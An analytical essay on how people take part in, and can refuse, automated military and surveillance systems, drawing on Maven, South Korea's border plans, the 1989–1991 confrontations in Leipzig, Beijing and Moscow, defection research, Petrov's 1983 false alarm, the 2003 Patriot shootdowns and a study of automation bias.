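# Human control and participation in automated military and surveillance systems

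## How people take part in automated military and surveillance systems

Automated military and surveillance systems are machines and software that watch borders and streets, sort through recordings, pick out targets and, in some cases, fire. Soldiers, police officers and analysts used to do this work. Every system still needs people to order it, build it, supply its data, repair it and, usually, approve its recommendations. But the number of people in these jobs is changing, which may weaken an old limit on how governments can use force.

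Armies and police forces have always needed many people, who could refuse an order, doubt it, leak it, work slowly, strike or change sides. This limited what commanders could do, because one who wanted a crowd shot had to find soldiers willing to shoot. Does that limit still hold once machines do much of the surveillance, target selection and firing? If it does, whose refusal still makes a difference?

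South Korea has long posted young troops along the Demilitarized Zone, the fortified strip that separates it from North Korea. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the defence ministry plans to cut the number of guards from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, replacing many with AI-enabled surveillance. The main reason is a shortage of young men, not fear of disobedience. The active force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025.

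This is still only a plan, and its feasibility is doubtful. The ministry estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI software, but it has around 500, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. Security rules also bar it from renting capacity from commercial cloud companies. The plan would still require people. The military intends to use mobile response units as well as cameras, and to hire private firms for more of its rear-area base security, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). The minister also wants some 50,000 technically trained non-commissioned officers to operate advanced weapons. Some of the work would therefore shift from conscripts on guard duty to technicians and contractors. These groups can refuse in different ways,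 since a private guard can resign but a conscript who walks off has deserted.

The clearest figures on the use of weapons concern the choice of targets, which comes before firing. US forces use software called Maven Smart System to identify and rank targets from large volumes of data. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation, developed it with technology companies in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, covers these exercises. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, 20 soldiers using Maven were about as efficient as a targeting cell that had employed 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* attributes the comparison to CSET.

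A hundredfold saving is probably an overestimate, because it comes from comparing an exercise with a war and leaves out the engineers who write and maintain the software. It is harder to dispute that there is a saving. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before.

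### Where people remain

Counting only the people next to the weapon misses most of those on whom it depends. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes "life-cycle" models of human control, which run from research and testing through use to retirement, because choices at each stage shape what a system later does. If suppliers and the surrounding population count too, people take part in eight places:

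- Political leaders and commanders order the system's use. They decide where it goes and against whom.
- Engineers, testers and data labellers build it. Data labellers mark up examples so that the software can learn what a vehicle or a face looks like.
- Companies supply it with chips, data storage and updates, and a company or its staff can decline to (supplier refusal).
- Operators run it. They are often dispersed operators, meaning many people in separate places, each running or supervising part of a system, with no single one controlling the whole.
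- Officers and analysts approve what it proposes, or reject it.
- Technicians maintain it. Cameras get dirty and software needs patching.
- Informants, and anyone who leaves a usable trace, inform it.
- Everyone within its reach lives under it, whether or not they do anything for it.

People can now contribute to surveillance without choosing to. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, claims to have gathered some 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its service to Ukraine. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the company collected these images by scraping the internet, a practice of uncertain legality. Unlike a neighbour who reports to the police and can keep quiet next time, the people pictured never decided to help, so they cannot choose to stop.

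People whose work the system uses can constrain it from inside by refusing an order, vetoing a target, or delaying until the moment has passed. Defection means that soldiers, police or officials withdraw their service in any way, from quiet shirking to changing sides. Opposition from outside means protest, armed resistance and sabotage by people whose cooperation the system never needed. The two sometimes overlap, since an engineer who plants a fault in the code commits sabotage with an insider's access. The distinction still matters because automation affects the two groups differently. A guard replaced by a machine can no longer choose to look the other way, while a smuggler can still try to cut the fence, though he may now face better cameras.

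### The loop, and two kinds of system

Discussions of military AI usually describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of detecting something, deciding what to do about it and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action. Bode explains that in a targeting system, this person either considers specific targets before an attack or picks from a list. A human on the loop watches while the system detects and fires, and can stop it, often only within a set time. When the human is out of the loop (Bode writes "off the loop"), no person can intervene in time.

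Much hangs on "in time". Operators of some air-defence systems have only seconds in which to authorise fire, which as Bode points out makes any real assessment of the target impossible. On paper these operators are in the loop or on it. If the seconds run out before they understand what they are looking at, they might as well be out of it. Bode warns that a person at the end of such a process can be ornamental, there for reassurance, and can still take the blame when something goes wrong. (Telling a real veto from a nominal one is the purpose of "meaningful human control", a proposed standard under which a person must have the knowledge, time and power to affect what a weapon does.)

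Systems can also be classified by what the machine does, not only by the person's position in the loop. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 similarly describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the directive's definition the most commonly cited, but adds that none is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees, so some weapons will be hard to classify.

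A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, suspects or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Examples include Maven and border cameras that raise an alarm for a guard to check. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that experts wrote by hand; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Some only describe the battlefield by merging many sensor feeds into one picture. Others predict what will happen next, or recommend and rank courses of action.

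Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often fails when applied to another. The obstacles to refusing support this, since they differ between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may make the last human choice before anyone knows which particular target it will hit, so any later doubts come too late. Someone using a decision-support system has a choice at every target, but may know nothing about the target beyond what is on the screen. That choice can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Bode reports that this bias grows under the pressure and stress typical of war.

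Speed makes this worse. Maven's ultimate goal, according to a CSET report quoted in Army Times, is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander taking them one at a time would have 3.6 seconds for each. A person would still make every decision, but it is hard to see what they could learn in that time that would lead them to say no.

### Why rulers need obedience

The idea that refusal can limit power rests on what political theorists call the consent theory of power. According to its simplest version, rulers have no power of their own and depend on many people obeying them.

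Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* is an early statement of the idea that rulers depend on the participation of the people they rule. He wrote it as a young man around 1550 (editors disagree about the year) to understand how a million people come to serve one tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that other subjects supply the eyes that spy on the people and the arms that beat them. When he wrote "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed" (Harry Kurz's 1942 translation), he meant that people could free themselves by no longer supporting the tyrant, without having to attack him.

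The third part of La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* discusses whose obedience a tyrant needs. La Boétie thought little of palace guards, remarking that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. He argued that a tyrant stays in power through a chain of people who benefit from his rule. Five or six people have his ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, six thousand hold office under the six hundred, and hundreds of thousands below those get some small benefit. The tyrant therefore depends more on some people's obedience than on others', since he loses only some grain if a peasant stops obeying but might lose his life if one of the six does.

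Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent action, turned the idea into a strategy for political movements. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, names six sources of a ruler's power:

1. authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command;
2. human resources, the number of people who obey and help, and how they organise;
3. those people's skills and knowledge;
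4. intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology;
5. material resources, including money, transport and communications;
6. sanctions, the punishments a ruler can apply.

Sharp argues that all six sources of a ruler's power depend on cooperation, including punishment, because people have to carry it out. If soldiers and police grow lax or mutiny, the ruler loses the means of forcing everyone else back to work. Sharp also claims that more extensive and detailed control over a society requires more cooperation. A surveillance system that watches more people with fewer staff would be a direct counterexample, at least if one counts only the watchers and not the people who build and supply the system. Some writers claim that AI could end rulers' dependence on people altogether.

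Critics usually object that people often obey without consenting, because they are afraid or cannot coordinate. For example, a company of a hundred soldiers might be ordered to fire on a crowd when none of them wants to, and their officers might be able to punish refusers as long as fewer than thirty refuse together. A soldier who expected only five others to refuse would fire. If all the soldiers reasoned this way, all hundred would obey even though none of them agreed with the order.

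Sharp wrote that when a united minority rules over people who lack organisations, the subjects "can be dealt with one by one". He therefore considered churches, unions, towns and other bodies through which people can act together very important. He also insisted that a punishment works only if people fear it enough to give in, which leaves them some choice even under threat.

Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, is generally sympathetic to Sharp but calls his focus on consent too individualistic. Workers who might walk out differ in pay, status, gender and ethnicity, and some have taken favours from the regime or joined in its repression. Employers can often replace workers easily. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone is both boss and subordinate, so dividing people into rulers and subjects explains little. Technology matters too, since people can organise with one another by telephone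 but mostly not through television. McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a feminist critique with the same main title, goes further, arguing that men's power over women rests in several ways on something other than consent. Even so, Martin judged Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories he compared it with.

These objections count more against the word "consent" than against the claim about dependence. The hundred soldiers in the example do not consent, but the officers still need them, and would be in trouble if thirty found a way to signal to each other. Suppose automation let five operators do the work of the hundred. Five people can reach an agreement more easily, and each one who refuses removes a fifth of the force. But five loyal people are also much easier to find, pay well and monitor than a hundred. The theory does not settle which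 effect is stronger, and the answer probably depends on details such as how long it takes to train a replacement.

### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow run from soldiers facing crowds in 1989 to drone crews in Ukraine, and they differ in almost everything. The same four questions apply to each:

1. Where did people stand in the system? The eight places listed above give the possible answers, and one person can occupy several.
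2. What could they know? Someone who cannot tell a false alarm from a real one, or a civilian from a fighter, has no grounds for refusing.
3. What could they do without permission? A formal right of veto may be worth less than the ability to stall or to leave a report unwritten.
4. Who or what could replace them? A refusal changes little if another soldier, another company or a machine can do the job by the next morning.

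A conscript guarding South Korea's border takes part as an operator. He knows what he can see and hear from his post, and he can fail to report something without asking anyone. So far his replacement has been another conscript, but the country has fewer conscripts every year, and a camera may replace him in future. One of the twenty soldiers working with Maven knows mostly what the software displays, and can reject a target or delay it. Hardly anyone would have noticed one person doing that in a cell of 2,000, but in a cell of twenty that person is a twentieth of the staff. How much this matters depends on how quickly the army can replace that person.

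## Soldiers ordered against crowds in Leipzig, Beijing and Moscow

Between 1989 and 1991, communist leaders assembled armed men to confront crowds in central Leipzig, Beijing and Moscow. In Leipzig and Moscow the men held back, and the leaders lost power soon afterwards. In Beijing a general declined to lead his troops, but they went in without him and the army killed hundreds of people. Commanders in all three cities depended on people for almost everything, so these cases provide a baseline for comparison with later, more automated systems.

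### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

The Leipzig protests grew out of Monday prayers at a church in the city centre, and Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, wanted them stopped. For 9 October the authorities assembled riot police and factory militias (part-time companies of armed workers), with army units in reserve. They were told to prevent the march or break it up. No clear order to shoot has been found, although many people in the city expected one.

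Tens of thousands of people came. The decision fell to Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district. Three of his fellow party secretaries had just joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which was broadcast over loudspeakers across the city. Hackenberg telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, but got no immediate decision. He then told the forces to pull back and use force only in self-defence. By the time Krenz rang back to agree, the march was well under way.

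It is hard to say that Hackenberg refused an order, because nobody told him to shoot and heard him say no. He had an instruction to stop the march, could see that only bloodshed would stop it, and had no superior on the line who would take responsibility for that. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) nevertheless counts East Germany in 1989 as a "loyalty shift", its term for an army not using large-scale force when a dictator wants it to, because the army stayed in its barracks. Honecker stepped down that month under pressure from colleagues who feared that his hard line would bring them all down.

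### Beijing, May and June 1989

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian was in a Beijing hospital after passing a kidney stone when his headquarters told him to report for an assignment. He commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite formation from neighbouring Hebei province. His superiors ordered him to bring 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May to enforce martial law, according to Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an English version of his trial record.

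Xu asked what the "other weapons" on the list were, learned that they were heavy machine guns, and objected. He said the protest was a mass political movement, so the leadership should settle it by political means. If force was necessary, he thought the armed police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that the lines are clear in combat, but that here "good people and bad people are mixed together", and he asked how anyone could carry out such a task. (Telling opponents from the population they live among is known as the identification problem.) He added that his superiors could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

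Xu then telephoned the order through to his army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, who testified that Xu said he could not command and that the others should decide who would. According to Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, his fellow officers persuaded him to change his mind the following day, and he began issuing instructions for the deployment. But Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, had decided the night before to strip Xu of his command.

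The leadership therefore replaced the general and kept his unit. The 38th tried to enter Beijing on 20 May, but residents filled the streets and stopped it. On the night of 3 June the army came back with tanks and live ammunition, and the 38th, now under other officers, led the advance from the west. Xu's notes from the May briefing mention 50,000 troops, so his 15,000 were under a third of the force even at full nominal strength. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators in June, but no whole unit joined the opposition.

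A military court tried Xu on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025), which takes the date from the video of the hearing. His lawyer argued that "passive non-execution" differed from obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion. The prosecutor answered that a commander who does not command is disobeying. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*. The public knew little of this until the six-hour recording appeared online on 25 November 2025, as Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports.

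### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia (then a Soviet republic), called for resistance from the Russian parliament building, and thousands of people gathered around it. A few of the tank crews sent into the city moved to guard the building.

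The most important order went to Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit, which was to prepare to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August with support from paratroopers and interior troops. Alpha's officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing a great many people, and they declined to go. Senior commanders in the airborne forces and the air force also stalled. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The coup collapsed on 21 August, when the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

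The testimony probably understates refusal in Beijing and overstates it in Moscow. Xu was speaking at a trial where refusal was the crime, so he had reason to play down his own. He denied, for instance, saying that the state and not the party should issue such an order, though his superior testified that he had. Torigian suspects that Xu did mention the legislature but never questioned the party's command of the army. Most of the Moscow officers told their stories after the coup had failed, when having refused helped an officer's career.

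### What they knew and who could replace them

Refusal was easier for Hackenberg, Xu and the Alpha officers because they understood that the people in front of them were mostly unarmed, and they could guess what armed force would do to the crowds. They did not have to rely on somebody else's software to make these judgments.

Hackenberg, Alpha and Xu differed in how much they could do without permission. Hackenberg was directing the forces and could pull them back. Alpha could delay until it was too late for a night assault. Xu could do little except refuse to take part himself. He had to pass the order on, did so under pressure from his superiors, and told the court that he had never obstructed his unit.

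The three cases differed most in how quickly someone else could do the job. Yang Shangkun removed Xu within a few hours, and then had two weeks to try again after the failure of 20 May. The Moscow plotters had few units capable of storming a defended building, and each was waiting to see whether the others would move. In Leipzig, overruling Hackenberg would have required a decision from Berlin within about an hour, and nobody there seems to have wanted to make it.

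### Why refusal spreads or stops

Sharp's claim that rulers depend on obedience doesn't explain why some refusals spread and others don't. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model offers a simple explanation. In a group of 100 soldiers, for example, each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must refuse before he will. A soldier with a threshold of 0 refuses on his own, and one with a threshold of 60 refuses only after 60 others have.

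Let F(r) be the number of soldiers whose threshold is r or lower. If r soldiers have refused, the total next rises to F(r), and the spread ends as soon as F(r) = r. In a company with one soldier at each threshold from 0 to 99, the man with threshold 0 refuses unprompted. The man with threshold 1 sees him and joins, those two are enough for the man with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have refused.

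If the soldier with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first man still refuses, but nobody is willing to be second, so F(1) = 1 and the refusals stop there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of refusals falls from 100 to 1.

| Change to the company | Soldiers who refuse |
|---|---|
| None (thresholds 0 to 99) | 100 |
| Threshold 40 becomes 41 | 40 |
| Threshold 1 becomes 2 | 1 |
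| Threshold 0 becomes 1 | 0 |

Two companies can therefore hold almost identical views and behave in opposite ways, and an officer could not tell them apart the day before. Rumours also matter a lot. Suppose that in the company that stopped at one refusal, the others hear, wrongly, that two men have refused. The two soldiers with threshold 2 now join, bringing the real total to three, and the rest follow one by one until all 100 have refused.

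This helps explain why the prosecutor at Xu's trial spent time reading out foreign news reports that the commander of the 38th had refused orders, along with leaflets from the square calling him a hero. Xu protested that outsiders had made much of this up and that he could not answer for all of it. But to a government worried that the next commander might refuse, such stories were nearly as harmful as an actual refusal.

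Others in Beijing might have followed. Torigian mentions seven retired generals who signed a letter calling for a peaceful solution and two retired marshals who did the same, but none of them had troops to withhold. He also explains that thresholds among serving officers were so high because, for that generation, rejecting Deng Xiaoping, the paramount leader, meant rejecting the party that gave their lives meaning, and because open resistance could implicate other people.

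One limit of the model is that it counts a general's refusal the same as a private's. Another is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards by supposing that there was, or wasn't, a gap between them. The model is more useful for understanding why these events are so hard to predict than for predicting them.

### Defection in the campaign data

Three cases can't show how often defection matters. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) uses data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which had major goals, such as bringing down a government or ending an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Defection meant a large-scale, systematic breakdown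 in carrying out a regime's orders, so a few deserters did not count.

Their best-known result on soldiers is that defections by security forces made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. This figure is easy to misread because it multiplies the ratio of successes to failures, not the probability of success. If campaigns without defections succeeded half the time, defections would roughly double the success rate, to about 98%.

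The paper's other figures rule out a forty-six-fold rise in the probability itself. About 48% of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no security defections, so roughly a quarter of all nonviolent campaigns (0.48 × 0.53) succeeded without them. The chance of success without defections was therefore at least 25%, and defections could at most have quadrupled it. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a review of the pair's later book, gives an increase of 60 per cent, which is far more believable. For violent campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant effect of defections.

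They had also expected soldiers to defect more readily when the regime's opponents were unarmed, but in their own test nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether the security forces defected. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think part of the problem is lumping different kinds of disloyalty together. When they separated these, they found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, to criticise the regime or voice support for the opposition, and to withdraw their support from the government, while violent campaigns made desertion and side-switching more likely.

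The pattern Dahl and colleagues describe is plausible, because a soldier facing rebels may die if he stays, and the rebels may offer him somewhere to go. A soldier facing a crowd is in less danger and can stay where he is and do nothing. Hackenberg's retreat and Alpha's delay look like shirking or withdrawal of support, and Xu's objection was mostly criticism. The Moscow tank crews who moved to guard the parliament fit less well, since they changed sides to join a largely unarmed crowd, but Dahl and colleagues describe tendencies.

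### Dividing the security forces

One way governments can guard against this danger is to divide their forces into rival bodies so that no general can seize power alone, which political scientists call counterbalancing. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces are more likely to defect where rulers have used a broad set of such precautions against coups. Rival units often have poor training and resentful officers, and their superiors struggle to monitor them.

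Dworschak (2020) argues in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that dividing forces by task has the opposite effect. If one body trains for foreign wars and another for unrest at home, each is better at its job, and soldiers who expect to win have less reason to leave. Xu made a similar point about the division of labour when he asked why the armed police could not handle Beijing.

Dworschak analysed 928 campaign-years (one year of one campaign) from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. He counted only openly switching sides as defection. His index of specialisation is 2√j + Σs², where j is the number of separate ground forces and each s is one force's share of all personnel. A country with a single force scores 2 + 1 = 3. One with five forces, the largest with 70% of the personnel and the others with 7.5% each, scores about 5. According to his model, raising the index from 3 to 5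 cuts the likelihood of defection in a given year from 76% to 14%.

The drop from 76% to 14% is a prediction for an otherwise average country with almost the lowest coup risk in the data, not an observed change. Putting the median coup risk into his published coefficients gives a smaller fall, from about 42% to 16%. Where coup risk is high, the effect probably reverses, since the division there is more likely to be counterbalancing. Only 415 of the 928 observations were complete, and he estimated the missing values statistically. The direction of the effect seems fairly solid, but the drop from 76% to 14% is close to the strongest version of the result.

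Tunisia illustrates the argument. Under President Habib Bourguiba, the army was well funded and a separate interior force dealt with unrest. When he called in the army against uprisings in 1978 and 1984, it obeyed but resented the job. His successor, Ben Ali, kept the army small and poorly funded, and in 2011 the units least equipped to face mass protests defected.

Rulers can also choose soldiers who would lose everything if the ruler fell. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, describe how Saddam Hussein put his younger son in charge of a new Special Republican Guard and filled it with Sunnis, loyal tribesmen and men from his home area. They argue that such personalised forces deter uprisings, are more willing to repress those that happen, and make a transition to democracy less likely afterwards. They also think skill matters little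 for this work. A former mercenary in Libya recalled that crowds in Tripoli ran away after his unit killed three or four people at the front.

Chin and colleagues and Dworschak disagree about whether competence or personal loyalty counts for more. In terms of the threshold model, both are ways of raising thresholds, and a government might well use both. (A machine in place of a soldier would have no threshold at all.)

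### Do soldiers bring regimes down, or leave those already falling?

Soldiers have an obvious motive to abandon a government that is about to lose, which Dworschak calls bandwagoning. If this were the only reason soldiers defected, their defections would be a response to the regime's coming fall and would not help explain it.

Stephan and Chenoweth's data cannot settle this, and they say their design does not allow causal conclusions. The data include each campaign once, in its peak year, and count any defection up to the campaign's end, so a mutiny in the first week looks the same as a change of sides on the last day. A movement's strength may also explain both the defections and the success. Dahl et al. (2021), in *Violent and nonviolent tactics*, argue that a movement's ability to mobilise people affects both its choice of tactics and its prospects, and a huge crowd might also unnerve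 soldiers. If personalised forces deter uprisings, the campaigns in the data also come disproportionately from countries where soldiers were already more likely to waver.

Croissant and colleagues avoid part of the timing problem by recording the army's initial reaction. They found 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protesters demanded a dictator's departure, the police could not contain them, and the dictator needed the army. Moscow in 1991 is not among them. The army used large-scale violence in 19 cases, shifted its loyalty in 15 and staged a coup in 6.

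Leaders lost power within a year in 13 of the 15 cases where the army shifted its loyalty, but also in 12 of the 19 where it attacked the protesters. That gap is smaller than the theory would suggest. In Venezuela in 1958, part of the army cracked down, but the dictator still fell after other soldiers mutinied. Five years later, 12 of the 15 countries in the first group were democracies, compared with only 5 of the 19 in the second, which is a much larger gap. Some of it is probably not due to the army's choice, because countries whose armies refuse to shoot may have been better candidates for democracy anyway.

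Both accounts are probably right about different soldiers. In the company of 100, the first few refuse when the outcome is uncertain and they might go to prison. The ninetieth has watched 89 others defect and is joining the winning side. He would have stayed without the early refusers, so they helped cause his defection, even though most defectors follow because others have already defected. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* similarly describes defection as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, since soldiers who leave because they expect the regime to lose make it more likely to lose.

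Foreign governments can also shape soldiers' expectations. Dworschak, drawing on earlier work by the sociologist Sharon Nepstad, links disloyalty in East Germany to Gorbachev's decision not to intervene in 1989. Hackenberg would have known that Soviet tanks were not coming to help him. Xu had no comparable reason to think that Deng would lose, so his objection is harder to explain as bandwagoning.

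### Fewer successes since 2010

*The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) reports figures from Erica Chenoweth showing that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in the 1990s and has been 34% since 2010. Chenoweth considered seven possible explanations. Three involve changes outside the movements: regimes are more entrenched, governments have learned how to divide movements from within, and the United States is less willing to promote democracy. The other four are that movements have become smaller, rely too much on street demonstrations, organise through social media (which makes them easier to watch), and more often tolerate a violent fringe.

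Chenoweth favours the explanations about the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Holmberg, then a graduate student, compared campaigns from 1945–1999 with those from 2000–2013 and found that the later ones had weaker mobilisation and were less successful at putting pressure on the people and resources a government depends on. His data barely cover the worst years, and he could not test the effects of social media or of relying on demonstrations.

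Chenoweth may be too quick to dismiss changes on the government's side. In Croissant and colleagues' list, armies shifted their loyalty in 11 of the 21 cases between 1974 and 1999, but in only one of the eight between 2011 and 2014 (Tunisia). Seven of those eight were in the Arab world, where Chin and colleagues say personalised security forces were common, so the drop may have more to do with where the uprisings happened than with any general change in armies. The two kinds of explanation also overlap, because a crowd half the size gives a soldier less reason to think the government will lose and makes it less likely that he knows somebody in it.

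## Operators and missile-warning machines, 1983 and 2003

The officers in Leipzig, Beijing and Moscow knew without a computer's help that the crowds were mostly unarmed, but an operator watching for incoming missiles often has only computer data about them, and minutes or seconds to decide whether to believe it. In September 1983 a Soviet officer correctly judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false. In March and April 2003 American crews of Patriot, an air-defence missile system, acted on false warnings and killed three airmen from their own side.

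### Petrov's night shift

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko reported a launch from the United States, then four more within minutes. The word "launch" lit up in red, and the computer rated the warning highly reliable.

An officer had reasons to believe the 1983 alarm. President Reagan had announced his missile-defence plan that spring, as Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None*. Soviet forces were also on alert for retaliation after shooting down a Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm, killing 269 people.

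Most of the evidence about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He had helped write the instructions for using Oko, knew how new it was and did not trust it. Colleagues who checked the satellite pictures could not confirm a launch. Ground radar could have shown whether missiles were coming, but only once they had climbed above its horizon, perhaps a quarter of an hour into a flight of about thirty minutes. Petrov reported a false alarm without waiting for that, and said afterwards that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The radars picked up nothing. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

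Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to report the warning to his superiors and say whether he thought it was real. Oko could not fire missiles on its own, but his silence might still have been dangerous. By his own account, the reports of several launches had already triggered an automatic alert to the General Staff, who without his assessment would have had a warning and no reason to doubt it.

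Petrov seems to have stopped a false alarm at an early stage, and later stages might or might not have stopped it too. When an American group honoured him in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations replied that neither country could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system, because radars and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. If so, the radars would have exposed the error whatever Petrov reported. But Russia had an obvious interest in making its procedures look safe. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the Soviet leadership was so primed for an attack that it might have retaliated very quickly. Nobody can know how the leadership would have behaved under time pressure. Petrov believed that the professional soldiers who shared his rota could have reported an attack.

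### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises it (human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as having "automated operations" with human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

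The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot works lower down, in airspace where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army originally advised crews not to use automatic mode, but that changed after the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had used it in the war against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception. The Army was pleased with Patriot, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience.

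In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw what looked like a weapon coming straight at them. According to the British board of inquiry, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, they sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their battery lacked its full communications equipment, so they had little access to the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

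The board concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had dealt more with generic threats than with false alarms. It is less certain what would have happened if they had done nothing, because the sources point to different operating modes. The board describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests that the system was in semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that units could "remain" in automatic mode after the accident, which suggests that they were already using it.

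After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any could fire. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

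The tactical director had either forgotten which mode the batteries were in or never known. Only being on standby kept them from firing, and he took them off standby without deciding to attack anything.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for him, on the ground that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, since both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He is not a neutral judge, having warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper that the Army ignored, although one of the Army's own investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back and counts the Patriot shootdowns among accidents to which flaws in buying and developing software contributed. (Petrov's superiors reprimanded him too, for leaving his duty log incomplete.)

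### How readily people give way to a machine

Two accidents and one near miss are too few to show how common automation bias is. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then did ten rounds of identifying a partly or fully obscured plane, with seven or ten seconds to look at it. After answering, most received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

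People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With two possible answers, random advice should contradict a person's first choice about half the time, so if hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed with them, people gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements. Not all of this was automation bias, because half the advice was correct and some of it came from humans. People switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively tested and trained.

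Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on the AI's advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answers on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

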